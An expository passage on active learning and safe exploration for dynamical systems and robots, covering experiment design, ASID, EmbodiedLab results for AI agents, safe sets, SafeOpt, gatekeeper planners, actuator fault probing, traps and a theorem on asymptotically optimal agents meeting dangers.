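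A designer who knows roughly where the system will operate can explore only that region. Arbelaiz, Arora and Pillow (2026), in *Information-theoretic receding-horizon active learning of nonlinear dynamical systems*, plan inputs that reduce uncertainty about the system's motion, averaged over a chosen range of states and inputs. They test the method on a *bistable* system, which has two resting points separated by a barrier and behaves much like a ball in a landscape with two valleys. Small disturbances can keep the ball moving around one valley for a long time, so a passive observer collects many similar data points and learns little about the other valley.

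The learner's single actuator pushes directly on only one of the two state coordinates, with a strength that varies with position. The learner knows neither this strength nor the shape of the landscape, and has 250 observations to learn both. At each step, the planner simulates 200 possible input sequences under 100 combinations of parameters and noise, and refines the set seven times, for a total of 140,000 simulated paths per input applied.

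Arbelaiz and colleagues compared the planner's inputs with no input and with three signals that ignored the data: white noise, a sine wave and *pink noise*, in which slow variations are stronger than fast ones. They gave these signals the same average power as the planned inputs and repeated each experiment 20 times. The planned inputs left much less uncertainty than white noise did. Pink noise performed best of the three signals. The researchers left the run with no input out of their comparison of final uncertainty, so they did not report how much worse it is not to act.

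Pink noise does well because it keeps pushing in the same direction for a while. If we ignore the slope of the valley, ten unit pushes in one direction move the ball ten units, while ten in random directions typically move it about three. An engineer who knows that the system has a barrier might therefore choose pink noise, which takes much less computation than planning. The planner doesn't need that knowledge, but it must look far enough ahead. Arbelaiz and colleagues tried horizons of 2, 5, 10 and 15 steps. With longer horizons, the planner generally learned faster and fewer runs ended with high uncertainty.

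If the designer knows which tasks are likely, task weights become possible again. Nguyen and Huynh use them for a machine that may have a weakened actuator and doesn't yet know its next task. After locating the probable fault, the agent ranks further tests by

w·(1 − E[G]²/E[G²]) / c,

where G is the fraction of strength the actuator still has, w is its importance for the likely tasks and c is the cost of the test. The bracket is the error that would remain after the best fixed correction. It is 0.1 for an actuator equally likely to have 50 or 100 per cent of its strength, and 0.003 for one equally likely to have 90 or 100 per cent. The agent would test the second actuator first only if it were about 36 times as important, or that much cheaper to test.

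### When designed inputs beat random ones

Designing an experiment takes effort, and Chatzikiriakos and colleagues work out when random inputs are nearly as good. Suppose the agent has to tell two models apart, and let U be the list of all its inputs during the experiment. The information those inputs supply is Uᵀ·W·U, where the matrix W depends on the models. Each eigenvalue of W is the information that one particular pattern of inputs supplies per unit of squared input.

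Random inputs of equal strength use all patterns equally, so they yield the mean eigenvalue per unit of squared input. The best design puts the whole budget into the pattern with the largest eigenvalue, so the benefit of design depends on the ratio of the largest eigenvalue to the mean. When all eigenvalues are equal, even an agent that knew the true system couldn't improve on random inputs.

In the earlier example, one coefficient is uncertain and is either 0.1 or 0.2. If nine other inputs drive only parts the agent already understands, nine-tenths of a random signal's power is wasted, and a designed signal supplies ten times as much information. But the noise also supplies some information whichever inputs the agent uses, so design reduces the number of steps by less than a factor of ten. If the total input power equals the noise variance, the bound for 99 per cent confidence requires about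 680 steps with random inputs and 370 with designed ones. With 100 times as much input power, it requires about 68 and 8. Design therefore helps most when the uncertainty is confined to a few directions and the inputs are strong compared with the noise.

In their first simulation, four candidate systems differed in only three matrix entries, and designed inputs identified the true system much faster than random inputs. A rival design that tried to estimate every parameter was faster than random inputs but slower than the designed ones. In the second simulation, the 20 wrong candidates differed randomly from the true system in every entry. Designed inputs still did best, but by a much smaller margin, and the rival design did about as well as random inputs.

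In these simulations, the agent designed good inputs without knowing the true system. It chose a candidate system at random, with candidates that fitted the data better more likely to be chosen, and designed the next inputs as if that candidate were true. In the second simulation, this worked about as well as redesigning the inputs in each phase with knowledge of the true system.

Chatzikiriakos and colleagues also give a rule for when to stop. The agent adds up each candidate's squared prediction errors, measured in units of the noise variance. It stops when one candidate's total is lower than every other total by more than 2·log(N/δ), where N is the number of other candidates and δ is the acceptable chance of error. For 20 other candidates and a 1 per cent chance of error, the required difference is about 15.

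### One informative trial on a real robot

A robot's simulator often has the right equations but the wrong parameter values. *ASID* (Memmel, Wagenmaker et al., 2024) uses such a simulator to design a single experiment for the real robot. Suppose the robot must hit a ball of unknown mass to a particular spot. A policy trained with the wrong mass will almost certainly miss, but nearly any contact with the ball reveals the mass. The simulator may therefore be accurate enough to train the robot to run the experiment, even if it is too inaccurate to train it for the task.

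The method has four steps:

1. In simulation, train an exploration policy that makes the motion as sensitive as possible to the unknown parameters.
2. Run that policy once on the real robot.
3. Replay the same actions in the simulator with different parameter values, and keep the values that best reproduce the real motion.
4. Train a policy for the task in the corrected simulator, and use it on the real robot without further training.

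For the first step, Memmel and colleagues use the A-optimal criterion. If the simulator predicts the next state as f(x, u) plus Gaussian noise, the Fisher information about a parameter θ is

I(θ) = (1/σ²) · Σ E[(∂f/∂θ)²].

In the room example, f is a·x + b·u, so the derivative with respect to b is u, which gives the earlier result of E[u²]/σ² per step. For a simulator without usable derivatives, the method compares runs with slightly different parameter values. Since the true parameter values are unknown, the method averages the criterion over a range of plausible ones.

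Memmel and colleagues first tested the method in simulation, using one simulator in place of the real world. In one task, the robot had to balance a rod on a ledge without knowing how the rod's mass was distributed. In another, it had to hit a golf ball to a target across a surface with unknown friction.

| Method | Rod tilt, mass on the left | Mass in the middle | Mass on the right | Successful strikes |
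|---|---|---|---|---|
| One policy for all parameter values, no exploration | 26.7 | 13.1 | 1.1 | 9% |
| Random exploration | 12.4 | 4.2 | 15.3 | 11% |
| ASID's exploration, with a neural network estimating the parameters | 17.7 | 4.7 | 10.0 | 11% |
| ASID | 0.0 | 0.7 | 0.0 | 28% |

The third row shows that a well-chosen experiment helped the robot little until it also had a reliable way to interpret the result, because the network performed poorly on motions it hadn't seen in training. Even the full method missed on nearly three-quarters of its golf attempts.

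On a real robot arm, ASID balanced the rod in six of nine trials, while a policy trained for all mass distributions without a real experiment failed in all nine. ASID succeeded in only one of three trials with the mass near the middle, where the data left the parameters ambiguous. In tabletop shuffleboard, the robot had to slide a puck into a target zone on a waxed board, and each shot slightly changed the friction by displacing the wax. ASID succeeded in seven of ten shots and the comparison policy in three. With so few shots, two policies that each succeed half the time would differ by four or more successes in about 12 per cent of such comparisons. The real trials didn't include random exploration, so the evidence that a designed experiment beats a random one comes from the simulations.

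### Learning how to explore

ASID sets Fisher information in advance as the goal of exploration. An agent could instead learn which experiments help by training on many related problems and receiving a reward only for the final performance, but this is difficult. In the earlier game with two boxes, a player who pays 1 to read the label but hasn't yet learned to use it picks a box at random and earns 4 on average, while one who never reads it earns 5. Early training therefore discourages reading the label, and a player who stops reading it can't learn how to use it.

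*Decoupling Exploration and Exploitation for Meta-Reinforcement Learning without Sacrifices* (2020) describes this as a chicken-and-egg problem. Exploring well doesn't help the agent until it can use the results, and it can't learn to use results it never collects. The paper's method, DREAM, avoids this problem by giving each training problem an identifying number. The agent first learns to solve each problem with the number supplied, which reveals the facts that affect the best behaviour. Separately, it learns to explore by being rewarded for collecting those facts. In the box game, the agent would learn to open the box that holds the prize and, separately, to read the label. On a new problem the agent has no number, so it explores and uses what it finds.

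The separation also keeps the agent from exploring things that don't affect the task, such as the colour of the boxes. The paper reports strong results on problems that require complex exploration. It also proves that the method can need far less training data in problems with a finite number of states and actions. But the method needs related training problems that someone can tell apart and number.

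### Thirty-five experiments in a simulated laboratory

All of these methods start with a list of unknown parameters and a model of how they affect the data. An agent with only a goal has to work out what to measure. *EmbodiedLab* (Gao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) tests this in a simulated laboratory with 35 experiments from mechanics, electricity, optics, thermal physics and chemistry. The agent controls a robot arm and sees through three cameras. It receives a goal, such as finding the concentration of an acid, but no procedure. The hidden parameters are new each time, and the agent can learn about them only by setting up instruments and reading them.

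Thirty of the tasks specify what to find out. In the other five, the agent has to build the best design it can, such as a bridge that carries as much load as possible. Guessing rarely works, since the best fixed answer is close enough in only 4 per cent of cases on average on the first 30 tasks, and textbook designs pass in 6 per cent of cases on the other five.

Claude Opus 5.5, the best of seven frontier agents, succeeded on 41.4 per cent of the tasks. GPT-6 Astra reached 35.7 per cent and GPT-6.1 Sol 25.7 per cent, while none of the other four exceeded 8.6 per cent. To find out why the agents failed, Gao and colleagues took parts of the work away from three of them on five tasks, one from each discipline. The last row of the table covers 27 tasks.

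| What the agent still had to do | GPT-6 Astra | DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Operate the equipment and read the instruments | 20% | 0% | 0% |
| Choose the method and read the instruments | 90% | 80% | 70% |
| Read the instruments | 80% | 70% | 40% |
| Calculate the answer from written readings | 96% | 96% | 100% |

Giving the agents a written method made no difference while they still had to operate the equipment. When software carried out every operation, their success rates rose from at most 20 per cent to at least 70 per cent. So on these tasks the agents mostly knew what to test but failed to carry out the tests, for example by letting an object slip or knocking it over. Better depth perception and automatic path planning changed success rates by at most 10 percentage points, because they didn't help with gripping and placing.

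The five tasks were standard experiments, such as measuring a spring's stiffness or a lens's focal length. Physics textbooks give methods for these, so the results don't show whether the agents could design an experiment for an unfamiliar system. The agents also still needed judgement when they had a written method to follow. When the operations were done for them, they did somewhat worse with the method than without it, partly because they followed its steps too rigidly. For example, some read a pointer before the tray had stopped moving. The drop was only 10 percentage points for two of the three agents.

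Knowing when to stop is a separate skill, and the five design tasks test it most directly. The equipment differs from the textbook model in hidden ways, so an agent has to build a design, measure it, and decide whether another attempt is worth the time and material. In 80 per cent of the runs, the agents measured at most one design. That figure overstates how often they chose to stop too soon, because in 66 per cent of the runs the agent never measured a design of its own, for example because lenses weren't mounted or weights weren't in place.

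Still, among the unsuccessful design runs that the agent itself ended, 51 per cent had more than a third of the budget left. Only 20 per cent of all design runs ended with a better design than the textbook one, and every successful run had departed from the textbook design.

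## Probing without leaving the safe set

A failed experiment in a simulated laboratory wastes only time and materials, but on a real machine it can cause damage or injury. The agent must therefore verify before acting on a real machine that every possible result is acceptable.

The *safe set* contains the states and actions that are acceptable under every parameter value the agent has not yet ruled out. At the start, the agent usually has at least a *fallback*, a policy known to be acceptable, such as leaving a heater off or driving slowly. As the agent uses data to rule out more values, the safe set grows, because each action has to be acceptable under fewer remaining values.

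Suppose a building stores heat using cheap night-time electricity. Its temperature follows the same equation as the room's, with x now the rise above the usual level. Draughts change the temperature by at most 1 degree per step, and the rise may not exceed 10 degrees. Under a constant setting u, the rise can reach (b·u + 1)/(1 − a), so the highest safe setting is

u_max = (10·(1 − a) − 1) / b,

using the largest values of a and b that the agent still considers possible. If the true values are a = 0.5 and b = 1, the agent could safely use a setting of 4. What it can justify depends on what it knows:

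| What the agent does not know | Highest safe setting at first | After a year with the heater off |
|---|---|---|
| a, which could be 0.5 to 0.8 | 1 | About 4 |
| b, which could be 0.5 to 4 | 1 | 1 |

As in the room, the agent can learn a from draughts alone, but not b. To raise the limit in the second case, it therefore has to run the heater at a setting of 1 or less, which it already knows is safe.

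The safe set can grow while the agent runs its fallback if the unknown parameter is passively identifiable, but if only action reveals the parameter, the agent must first probe with actions already in the set. The designer has to test identifiability under the fallback, not under the policy intended for later use. For example, a fallback that kept the heater on low would gradually reveal b.

### Two worlds that look the same

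Sometimes no safe action reveals the parameter. Suppose the agent could be in a good world or a bad one, and the two respond identically to every action that is safe in both. One further action, R, is the best choice in the good world and causes a disaster in the bad one. A short proof shows what this costs a careful learner:

1. Until the agent first takes R, its observations have the same distribution in both worlds. Its choices depend only on those observations and perhaps on chance.
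2. The probability that it ever takes R is therefore the same in both worlds.
3. In the bad world, taking R means disaster. An agent that risks disaster with probability at most 1 per cent must take R with probability at most 1 per cent.
4. It therefore takes R with probability at most 1 per cent in the good world too.

If R is worth 1 per step more than the best safe action, an agent that knew it was in the good world would gain 1,000 over 1,000 steps. The careful learner gains at most 10 on average, so it forgoes at least 990. A better algorithm can't avoid this loss, because the proof covers every policy.

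The 1 per cent limit has to hold in each world separately. If the designer limits only the average risk and gives the bad world a probability of 0.5 per cent, the agent is allowed to take R immediately, even though R is certain to cause disaster in the bad world.

The proof also assumes that a single use of R in the bad world is always disastrous. If R caused disaster only 1 per cent of the time and otherwise gave a clear warning, the agent could accept the risk of trying it once. The agent could also distinguish the worlds by using outside information, such as a reading from a new sensor or a supervisor's answer, or by trying a weaker version of R that is safe in both.

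### Testing the brakes

A driver can often find a weaker version of a risky action. Ignoring reaction time, a car travelling at speed v on a road with grip μ needs v²/(2·μ·9.8) metres to stop. At 20 metres per second, that is 68 metres with a grip of 0.3 and 23 metres with a grip of 0.9. A driver who can't rule out 0.3 has to leave 68 metres, and ordinary cruising won't let them safely shorten that distance.

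Suppose the driver brakes at 4 metres per second squared and the tyres don't slip. The grip must then be at least 0.41, and the car can stop in 20²/(2 × 4) = 50 metres. If the grip is really 0.9, the car could stop in 23 metres, but the driver would have to brake harder to learn that.

If the grip is only 0.3, the tyres slip and the car slows by at most 2.9 metres per second squared. At 20 metres per second, it needs 18 metres more to stop than the driver expected, and it may also spin. At 5 metres per second, it needs 4.3 metres instead of 3.1. In this simple model the tyres slip at the same deceleration at either speed, so the driver learns as much from the slow test, at far less risk.

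The driver should therefore test the brakes at low speed on a clear road, where both outcomes are acceptable. The same test at full speed in traffic may be outside the safe set. The two-world argument doesn't apply to the low-speed test, because braking at low speed is safe on both surfaces and shows which one the car is on. But grip on a wet road tends to fall as speed rises, and ice may cover only part of a road, so the driver should still leave more than 50 metres.

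### Robust adaptive predictive control

*Robust adaptive predictive control* expands the safe set automatically. Like ordinary predictive control, it replans after every action, but it adds three steps:

1. It rules out any parameter value that could explain the latest reading only with a disturbance above a known limit.
2. It works out the range of states that a plan could lead to under every remaining value and every permitted disturbance.
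3. It accepts a plan only if the whole range stays within the limits and ends where a known controller can keep the system safe.

If the limit on disturbances is correct, the controller never rules out the true value. The set of possible values can only shrink, so the rest of an accepted plan remains safe at the next step and can serve as a fallback. These guarantees also require the parameters to stay fixed and the designer's equations to be right.

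In the building with unknown b, the agent starts at a setting of 1. Suppose there is no draught and the heater adds 1 degree. The agent must allow for a cold draught that hid another degree of heating, so b could be as high as 2. This raises the limit on the setting from 1 to 2. At a setting of 2, the agent can infer that b ≤ 1.5, which raises the limit to 2.7, and the next step raises it to 2.9. Each increase allows a stronger action, which reveals more about b. Without any draughts, the limit would approach 3. With a cold draught of maximum strength, it would reach 4, because the draught would then be hiding as much heating as the agent assumes in the worst case.

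The agent learns b here only because the task requires heat. If it didn't require heat, the ordinary version of this controller would leave the heater off and the limit would stay at 1. *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* criticises adaptive methods because they reduce their uncertainty as data arrive but don't determine when exploring would help.

### SafeOpt and its reachable safe set

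Predictive control needs equations with unknown numbers in them, but an engineer without such equations can still explore safely if similar settings give similar results. *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (Sui, Gotovos and colleagues, 2015) uses this idea to introduce SafeOpt, an algorithm that looks for the best-performing setting while keeping the performance of every trial above a threshold h.

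SafeOpt assumes that performance changes by at most L per unit of distance between settings. If performance at one setting is at least ℓ, every setting within a distance of (ℓ − h)/L must then be safe. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start with at least one setting known to be safe.
2. After each trial, calculate upper and lower bounds on the performance of every setting. SafeOpt uses a Gaussian process for this, a statistical model in which similar settings have similar results.
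3. Add every setting that the lower bounds and L prove to be safe.
4. Among the safe settings, consider those that might be the best and those that might enlarge the safe set. Try the one with the widest gap between its bounds.

Suppose the threshold is 0, L is 1 and the trials have no noise. Performance at setting 2 is 1.5, so every setting up to 3.5 is safe. Performance at 3.5 is 1, which extends the safe set to 4.5. Performance at 4.5 is 0.5, which extends it to 5. At 5, performance is 0, so the agent can't go any further. If performance is negative between 5 and 7 and then climbs to 3 at setting 10, the agent will never find that better setting.

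The settings that an agent can reach in this way form the *reachable safe set*. Sui and colleagues prove that, with high probability, every trial is safe and SafeOpt gets close to the best setting in this set. SafeOpt can't guarantee the best setting overall because, as in the two-world argument, the trials up to setting 5 are equally consistent with performance that never recovers. Repeating the starting setting doesn't help either, because even perfect knowledge of performance there proves settings safe only up to 3.5.

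SafeOpt was tested on synthetic data, film recommendations and electrical stimulation of the spinal cord, where a bad setting could cause a patient discomfort. It is a form of Bayesian optimisation, which Schoellig and colleagues describe as tuning a few controller settings from a small number of trials, often directly on hardware.

The safety guarantee depends on both L and the statistical model being right. Braking is a difficult case because a car's response can change abruptly when its wheels lock, so a successful stop at 4 metres per second squared is weak evidence that 4.5 is safe.

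### The windsurfer approach

A model can also be accurate for gentle control and badly wrong for aggressive control. The *windsurfer approach* deals with this by raising performance in small steps. Brian Anderson, who also analysed bursting, proposed it with Robert Kosut in *Adaptive robust control: on-line learning* (1991). The name refers to the way beginners learn to windsurf, gaining basic control before they try to go faster. The engineer proceeds as follows:

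1. Start with a rough model and a slow, cautious controller that keeps the system stable.
2. Use the model to design a slightly faster controller, and run it.
3. Compare the system's response with the model's prediction.
4. If they agree, go back to step 2. If they don't, improve the model using the new data, and redesign the controller before going any faster.
5. Stop when the response is fast enough or a better model no longer allows a faster one.

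Suppose the engineer of the room with a = 0.9 and b = 0.5 doesn't know that the unit reacts one step late. The model predicts that a temperature difference shrinks by a factor of 0.9 − 0.5·k per step, which makes k = 1.8 look ideal. If the delay is left out of the model, these are the results for a difference that starts at 1 degree:

| Gain k | Predicted difference after four steps | Actual difference after four steps |
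|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.42 |
| 1 | 0.03 | −0.31 |

At k = 0.2 the model looks excellent. At k = 1 the temperature overshoots, so the engineer learns of the missing delay while the room is still stable. Going straight to k = 1.8 would have caused large swings that shrink by only about 5 per cent per step, and above k = 2 the swings would grow.

The approach works when problems develop gradually, as they do here. It doesn't prove by itself that the next step is small enough, so the engineer also needs an estimate of how much model error the new controller can tolerate.

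### Checking a probe against a fallback

The previous methods keep the agent safe as it raises its performance. *A Formal gatekeeper Framework for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* instead lets a vehicle leave its planned route to gather information, provided it can return safely. The planner repeats this cycle:

1. Plan a backup path to the goal. Around it, build a tube that contains the vehicle's true state under every remaining parameter value and every disturbance up to a known limit.
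2. Plan informative detours of different lengths, each of which rejoins the backup path.
3. Build a tube around each detour. Reject the detour if the tube could hit an obstacle or if the vehicle might need more control effort than it has.
4. Reject any detour that would push the predicted cost of the mission over budget.
5. Take the remaining detour with the best score, or follow the backup path if there is none. Use the new data to narrow the range of parameters.

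The score is exp(−λ·T)·Δ, where Δ is the predicted narrowing, T is the length of the detour, and λ sets how strongly the planner prefers early information. To predict the narrowing, the planner works out which parameter values it could still confuse after the detour. If disturbances never exceed ε, two values of b that differ by Δb can both survive a reading when

|Δb·u| ≤ 2·ε.

When u is zero, this holds for any two values, so a detour earns credit for learning b only if it uses the actuator.

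The safety proof works by induction. The vehicle starts with a safe path, and every detour ends where it can resume one, so it always has a safe way to continue. The proof assumes that state measurements are perfect, that the limit on disturbances is correct and that the vehicle stays inside its tubes. The guarantee on cost also assumes that narrowing the range of parameters never raises the cost of the backup path.

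In simulation, a quadrotor with an unknown drag coefficient flew one informative detour of six seconds. The range of possible values shrank by 88 per cent, and the mission's cost was 82.5 per cent of the baseline, a mission without learning. With two unknown coefficients in a narrow corridor, the planner had to reject many detours as unsafe. One range shrank by 89 per cent but the other by only 34 per cent. The cost still fell to 81.3 per cent of the baseline.

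The baseline in both tests learned nothing, so they don't show whether the detours were better than ordinary passive learning. The 2026 planner in *Trajectory Planning for Safe Dual Control with Active Exploration* extends the framework and includes that comparison. It also includes a controller that gives information a fixed weight in its cost function. These are the times in seconds, all from simulation:

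| Task | No learning | Passive learning | Fixed weight on information | Planner with checked detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, scenario 1 | 18.68 | 10.78 | 13.98 | 9.96 |
| Quadrotor, scenario 2 | 16.00 | 11.76 | 11.96 | 11.64 |
| Quadrotor, scenario 3 | 15.94 | 11.70 | 11.92 | 11.54 |
| Racing lap, unknown tyre grip | 244.85 | 77.10 | 77.90 | 76.40 |

The planner is fastest in every row, but passive learning alone accounts for at least 90 per cent of the time saved. The paper gives no measure of spread for these times, so the smallest differences may not be meaningful. Passive learning probably does well because the tasks themselves provide information about the unknown parameters. Drag affects a quadrotor whenever it moves, and a racing car uses much more of its grip than a car in ordinary traffic.

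The controller with the fixed weight explored too much. On the racing lap, it spent 71 seconds on informative driving, compared with 10.5 for the planner. It ended with a slightly narrower range for the grip but a slower lap.

### When a safety check averages over possible worlds

The racing planner can't build a reliable tube, so it tests each candidate policy in 1,000 simulated runs. Each run draws a grip value at random from the remaining range and adds random disturbances. The fallback is to follow the centre of the track slowly, and a run counts as safe if the car stays within its limits and reaches that fallback. The planner accepts a policy if a statistical upper bound on its failure rate is below a chosen tolerance.

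To test the effect of the tolerance, the researchers set the true grip to 0.45, the lowest value in the planner's range of possible grips. By the time of the test, data had narrowed that range to between 0.45 and 0.58.

| Tolerance | Failures in 1,000 simulated runs | Upper bound on failure rate | Result when the car drove for eight seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0 | 0.7% | No violation |
| 5% | 22 | 4.1% | Exceeded the tyre-force limit |
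| 10% | 66 | 9.4% | Exceeded the tyre-force limit |

Three runs are too few to establish failure rates, but the two violations plausibly occurred because the check averages risk over the remaining grip values, while the car drives on only one of them. If the 22 failures all occurred at the lowest values, the policy would fail every time the grip was below about 0.453. A 5 per cent limit on average risk would then allow near-certain failure on the most slippery road, as in the two-world argument.

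The guarantee also covers only one planning step at a time. If a policy had a 5 per cent chance of failing at each of 20 independent steps, the chance of at least one failure would be 64 per cent. To limit the chance of failure over the whole lap, a designer has to set a much lower tolerance for each step.

### Faults in actuators the current task does not use

The task is known while these vehicles explore, but Nguyen and Huynh study a robot that must check an unused actuator for a dormant fault before its next task is known. It must then decide, for each possible task, whether to attempt that task or use a fallback.

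Their method, Evidence-Gated Matched-Pulse Transport, has five steps:

1. In advance, record how the robot responds to a short pulse from each actuator, both when the actuator is healthy and when it has a known fault.
2. During operation, choose the pulse expected to reduce the risk to future tasks most for its cost. Compare the response with the recorded patterns, and update the probability that each actuator is faulty.
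3. If the response favours a fault, use its size to estimate how much strength the actuator has left. Otherwise, leave the estimate alone.
4. If the evidence is strong enough to raise an alarm, use up to two more pulses to improve the estimate.
5. For each possible task, adjust the commands to compensate for the fault and predict the result. Deploy the adjusted policy only if a cautious lower bound on its performance is high enough.

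Suppose an actuator is equally likely to have 50 or 100 per cent of its full strength. The method then multiplies commands by 1.2, which minimises the expected squared error. Doubling the commands would be right for the weak actuator but far too much for the healthy one.

The lower bound in the main tests is the predicted performance minus three standard deviations, and the robot attempts a task only if this bound is at least 0.85 on a scale where 1 is perfect. A prediction of 0.95 with a standard deviation of 0.02 gives a bound of 0.89, so the robot attempts the task. If the standard deviation is 0.05, the bound is 0.80 and the robot uses the fallback. Even if the robot never raises an alarm, it includes its remaining uncertainty about whether every actuator is healthy, so the bound may still be too low for some tasks.

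Nguyen and Huynh tested the method on six simulated robots. In 80 per cent of trials, one unused actuator dropped to 35 per cent of its strength. The robot could send one pulse every five rounds, so it could send about three to seven between the fault and the announcement of the next task. They compared the method with seven alternatives, including versions of ASID and OPAX adapted to the same set of pulses.

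| Robot | Actuators that might be faulty | Faults detected | Best rate among the alternatives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swimmer | 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| Hopper | 2 | 98.5% | 98.5% |
| HalfCheetah | 5 | 75.0% | 33.5% |
| Walker2d | 5 | 73.5% | 77.0% |
| Ant | 7 | 55.5% | 32.5% |
| Humanoid | 16 | 16.5% | 24.0% |

The method detected far more faults than any alternative on HalfCheetah and Ant, but on Humanoid three alternatives detected more, and even the best of them missed about three-quarters. The number of actuators probably explains much of this, since a robot with about five pulses can't test 16 actuators one by one. Across four of the robots, including Humanoid, the method detected more faults when it had more time, from 20 per cent with two opportunities to probe to 48 per cent with four and 69 per cent with six.

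On Humanoid, every method averaged about 0.99, although most faults went undetected. Each possible task uses a different one of the 16 actuators, so the next task needs the faulty one in only about 5 per cent of all trials. An undetected fault therefore has little effect on the average, but it could greatly affect the task that depends on that actuator.

Recovery also depends on estimating how much strength remains after a fault. On Hopper, the new method and its closest rival detected the same share of faults, but the new method scored 0.99 and the rival 0.89. The new method had already estimated the remaining strength from the same pulses, while the rival started the recovery stage without an estimate. This advantage was largest for severe faults and mostly disappeared for mild ones, where noise hid the small differences in the responses.

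Performance should have fallen below the lower bound at most 10 per cent of the time, but it did so in 15.4 per cent of cases across four robots. The rate for the best alternative was 16.7 per cent. The formula for the bound holds for any distribution with the stated mean and variance, so the excess suggests that the predictions were wrong or too confident.

The bounds did worse on two walking robots whose faults had a severity not found in the calibration data. The bounds failed 26.7 per cent of the time, even though the robots chose the fallback for 64 per cent of tasks. Without the rule in step 3, the robots chose the fallback for only 15 per cent of tasks, and the bounds failed 29.3 per cent of the time. The rule therefore made the bounds slightly more reliable but led the robots to attempt far fewer tasks.

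These results all come from simulation, where the robot returns to a saved state before each pulse. A real robot would have to start from wherever it was, and a sudden movement of an unused joint could make it fall. The rule for choosing pulses weighs their benefits against their drawbacks but contains no safety check. The designer of a real robot would have to add one, for example by building a tube around each pulse and rejecting any pulse that could end in a fall.

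## When the informative action may be irreversible

If a robot falls over while testing a joint, someone can usually stand it up again, but a rover that slides into a crater on Mars may stay there for good. The crater is then a *trap*, a state from which the agent can no longer reach good outcomes. Kosoy (2019), in *Delegative Reinforcement Learning*, defines a trap as a state that, once entered, makes regret grow in proportion to time, whatever the agent does next.

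The planners in the previous section could check a probe in advance because the designer had given them either equations with a few unknown numbers or a limit on how quickly performance changes. A more general agent has neither, so as far as it can tell, any action it has never taken could be the best one available or permanently ruin its prospects.

### Ergodicity

Most learning theory avoids this problem by assuming that traps don't exist. Moldovan and Abbeel (2012), in *Safe Exploration in Markov Decision Processes*, call an environment *ergodic* if some policy can take the agent from any state to any other. The agent can recover from every mistake there, so an exploration algorithm can favour whatever it has tried least. Moldovan and Abbeel point out that guarantees for exploration tend to rely on this assumption, although most physical systems would break before the agent had explored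 much.

Theorists can also get around traps by resetting the agent to its starting state at regular intervals, or by comparing it only with the best policy from its current position. Under that comparison, an agent in a trap has zero regret, because no other policy would do better from there. Kosoy notes that algorithms that achieve low regret of this kind in a wide enough range of environments eventually enter every trap they encounter.

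Moldovan and Abbeel replace the assumption of ergodicity with a requirement on the agent's policy. A policy is *δ-safe* if, whenever the agent is recalled, it can get home with probability at least δ, using only what it knows at the time to plan its return. Suppose a skier knows that one of two tracks leads out of a valley and the other ends at a cliff, but not which is which. A way home exists, but the skier has only a 0.5 probability of choosing it, so skiing down is δ-safe only for δ up to 0.5.

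Deciding whether a δ-safe policy exists is NP-hard, so no known method solves every large case in reasonable time. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore use a stricter condition that is quick to check but rejects some safe policies. They tested it on a simulated rover, using the terrain of a real area of Mars measuring two kilometres by one. The rover could drive down slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb only 5 degrees, so it could enter a crater that it couldn't leave.

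| Required probability of getting home | Reduction in uncertainty about the terrain |
|---|---|
| None | 3,214 |
| 98% | 7,680 |
| 90% | 12,660 |
| 70% | 35,975 |

The second column shows uncertainty, measured by entropy. The rover with no safety requirement learned the least, because it soon got stuck in a crater. A safety requirement can therefore help exploration when traps exist, although a very strict one still slows it down.

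The rover could measure heights from a distance, so it learned about a slope before driving down it. Moldovan and Abbeel consider this kind of advance learning critical for safety. *Safe Exploration in Finite Markov Decision Processes with Gaussian Processes* (2016) also simulates a rover, which starts with a set of places known to be safe and cautiously expands it, as SafeOpt does with settings. Neither method would help with a danger that can be detected only on contact, such as soft sand that looks like firm ground.

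### An agent that must try everything

*Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2020) studies an agent that has no such warning. Its environment never restarts, and how it responds may depend on everything that has happened so far. It could be any environment whose probabilities a computer can calculate.

Let V(π, h) be the average future reward, with later rewards counting for less, that policy π would earn after the history h. Rewards lie between 0 and 1, so V does too. Let V*(h) be the highest value that any policy could achieve from that point. An agent with policy π is *strongly asymptotically optimal* if, in every computable environment,

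V*(h) − V(π, h) → 0

with probability 1 as the history gets longer. It is *weakly* asymptotically optimal if this gap goes to zero on average over time. Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy from wherever it now is, so they forgive all past mistakes. They demand much less than low regret measured from the start.

Even so, Cohen and colleagues prove that such an agent will meet every danger that stays within its reach. Their theorem has three premises:

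- The agent is asymptotically optimal in every computable environment.
- The true environment contains no "heaven", meaning that no course of action brings nearly maximal reward forever.
- The danger remains accessible. Some recognisable situation keeps recurring, and a fixed plan carried out from there would cause the harmful event with at least some constant probability.

Suppose a machine has a lever, and each pull has a 1 in 1,000 chance of starting a fire that destroys the agent. The agent has pulled it 50 times and gained nothing. The argument then runs as follows:

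1. Imagine another environment that behaves exactly like the true one until the 51st pull and then pays the maximum reward forever. It is computable, so the agent's guarantee must cover it.
2. If the agent never pulls the lever again, its observations have the same distribution in both environments.
3. In the imaginary environment, the agent would then forever ignore an action worth 1 while earning clearly less than 1. It would not be asymptotically optimal there.
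4. An asymptotically optimal agent must therefore pull the lever a 51st time. The same argument applies to the 52nd pull and every later one.

The chance of surviving n pulls is 0.999 to the power n, which is 37 per cent for 1,000 pulls and 0.7 per cent for 5,000, and it approaches zero as n grows.

Under the theorem, any given event will, with probability 1, either happen or become inaccessible. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or loses the ability to do so, for example because someone removes the lever that would destroy it. Cohen and colleagues call the second outcome *incapacitation*, because an advanced agent in the real world would have to lose much of its ability to act before it could no longer harm itself. For weakly optimal agents, the theorem covers only dangers that the agent encounters in a lasting share of its time steps.

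The theorem doesn't specify when this will happen, so the agent might work well for a very long time beforehand. It also doesn't apply to a danger that was never accessible. But it covers well-known methods. For example, a version of Thompson sampling is weakly asymptotically optimal in this general setting, and it keeps trying everything even when the environment contains a heaven.

### Which premise to give up

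A designer could narrow the list of environments, for example by assuming that the lever's effect never changes. Then 50 useless pulls would be strong evidence that the 51st would be useless too, and the agent could stop. But the assumption might be wrong, and the agent would still have to make the first pull, which could be fatal.

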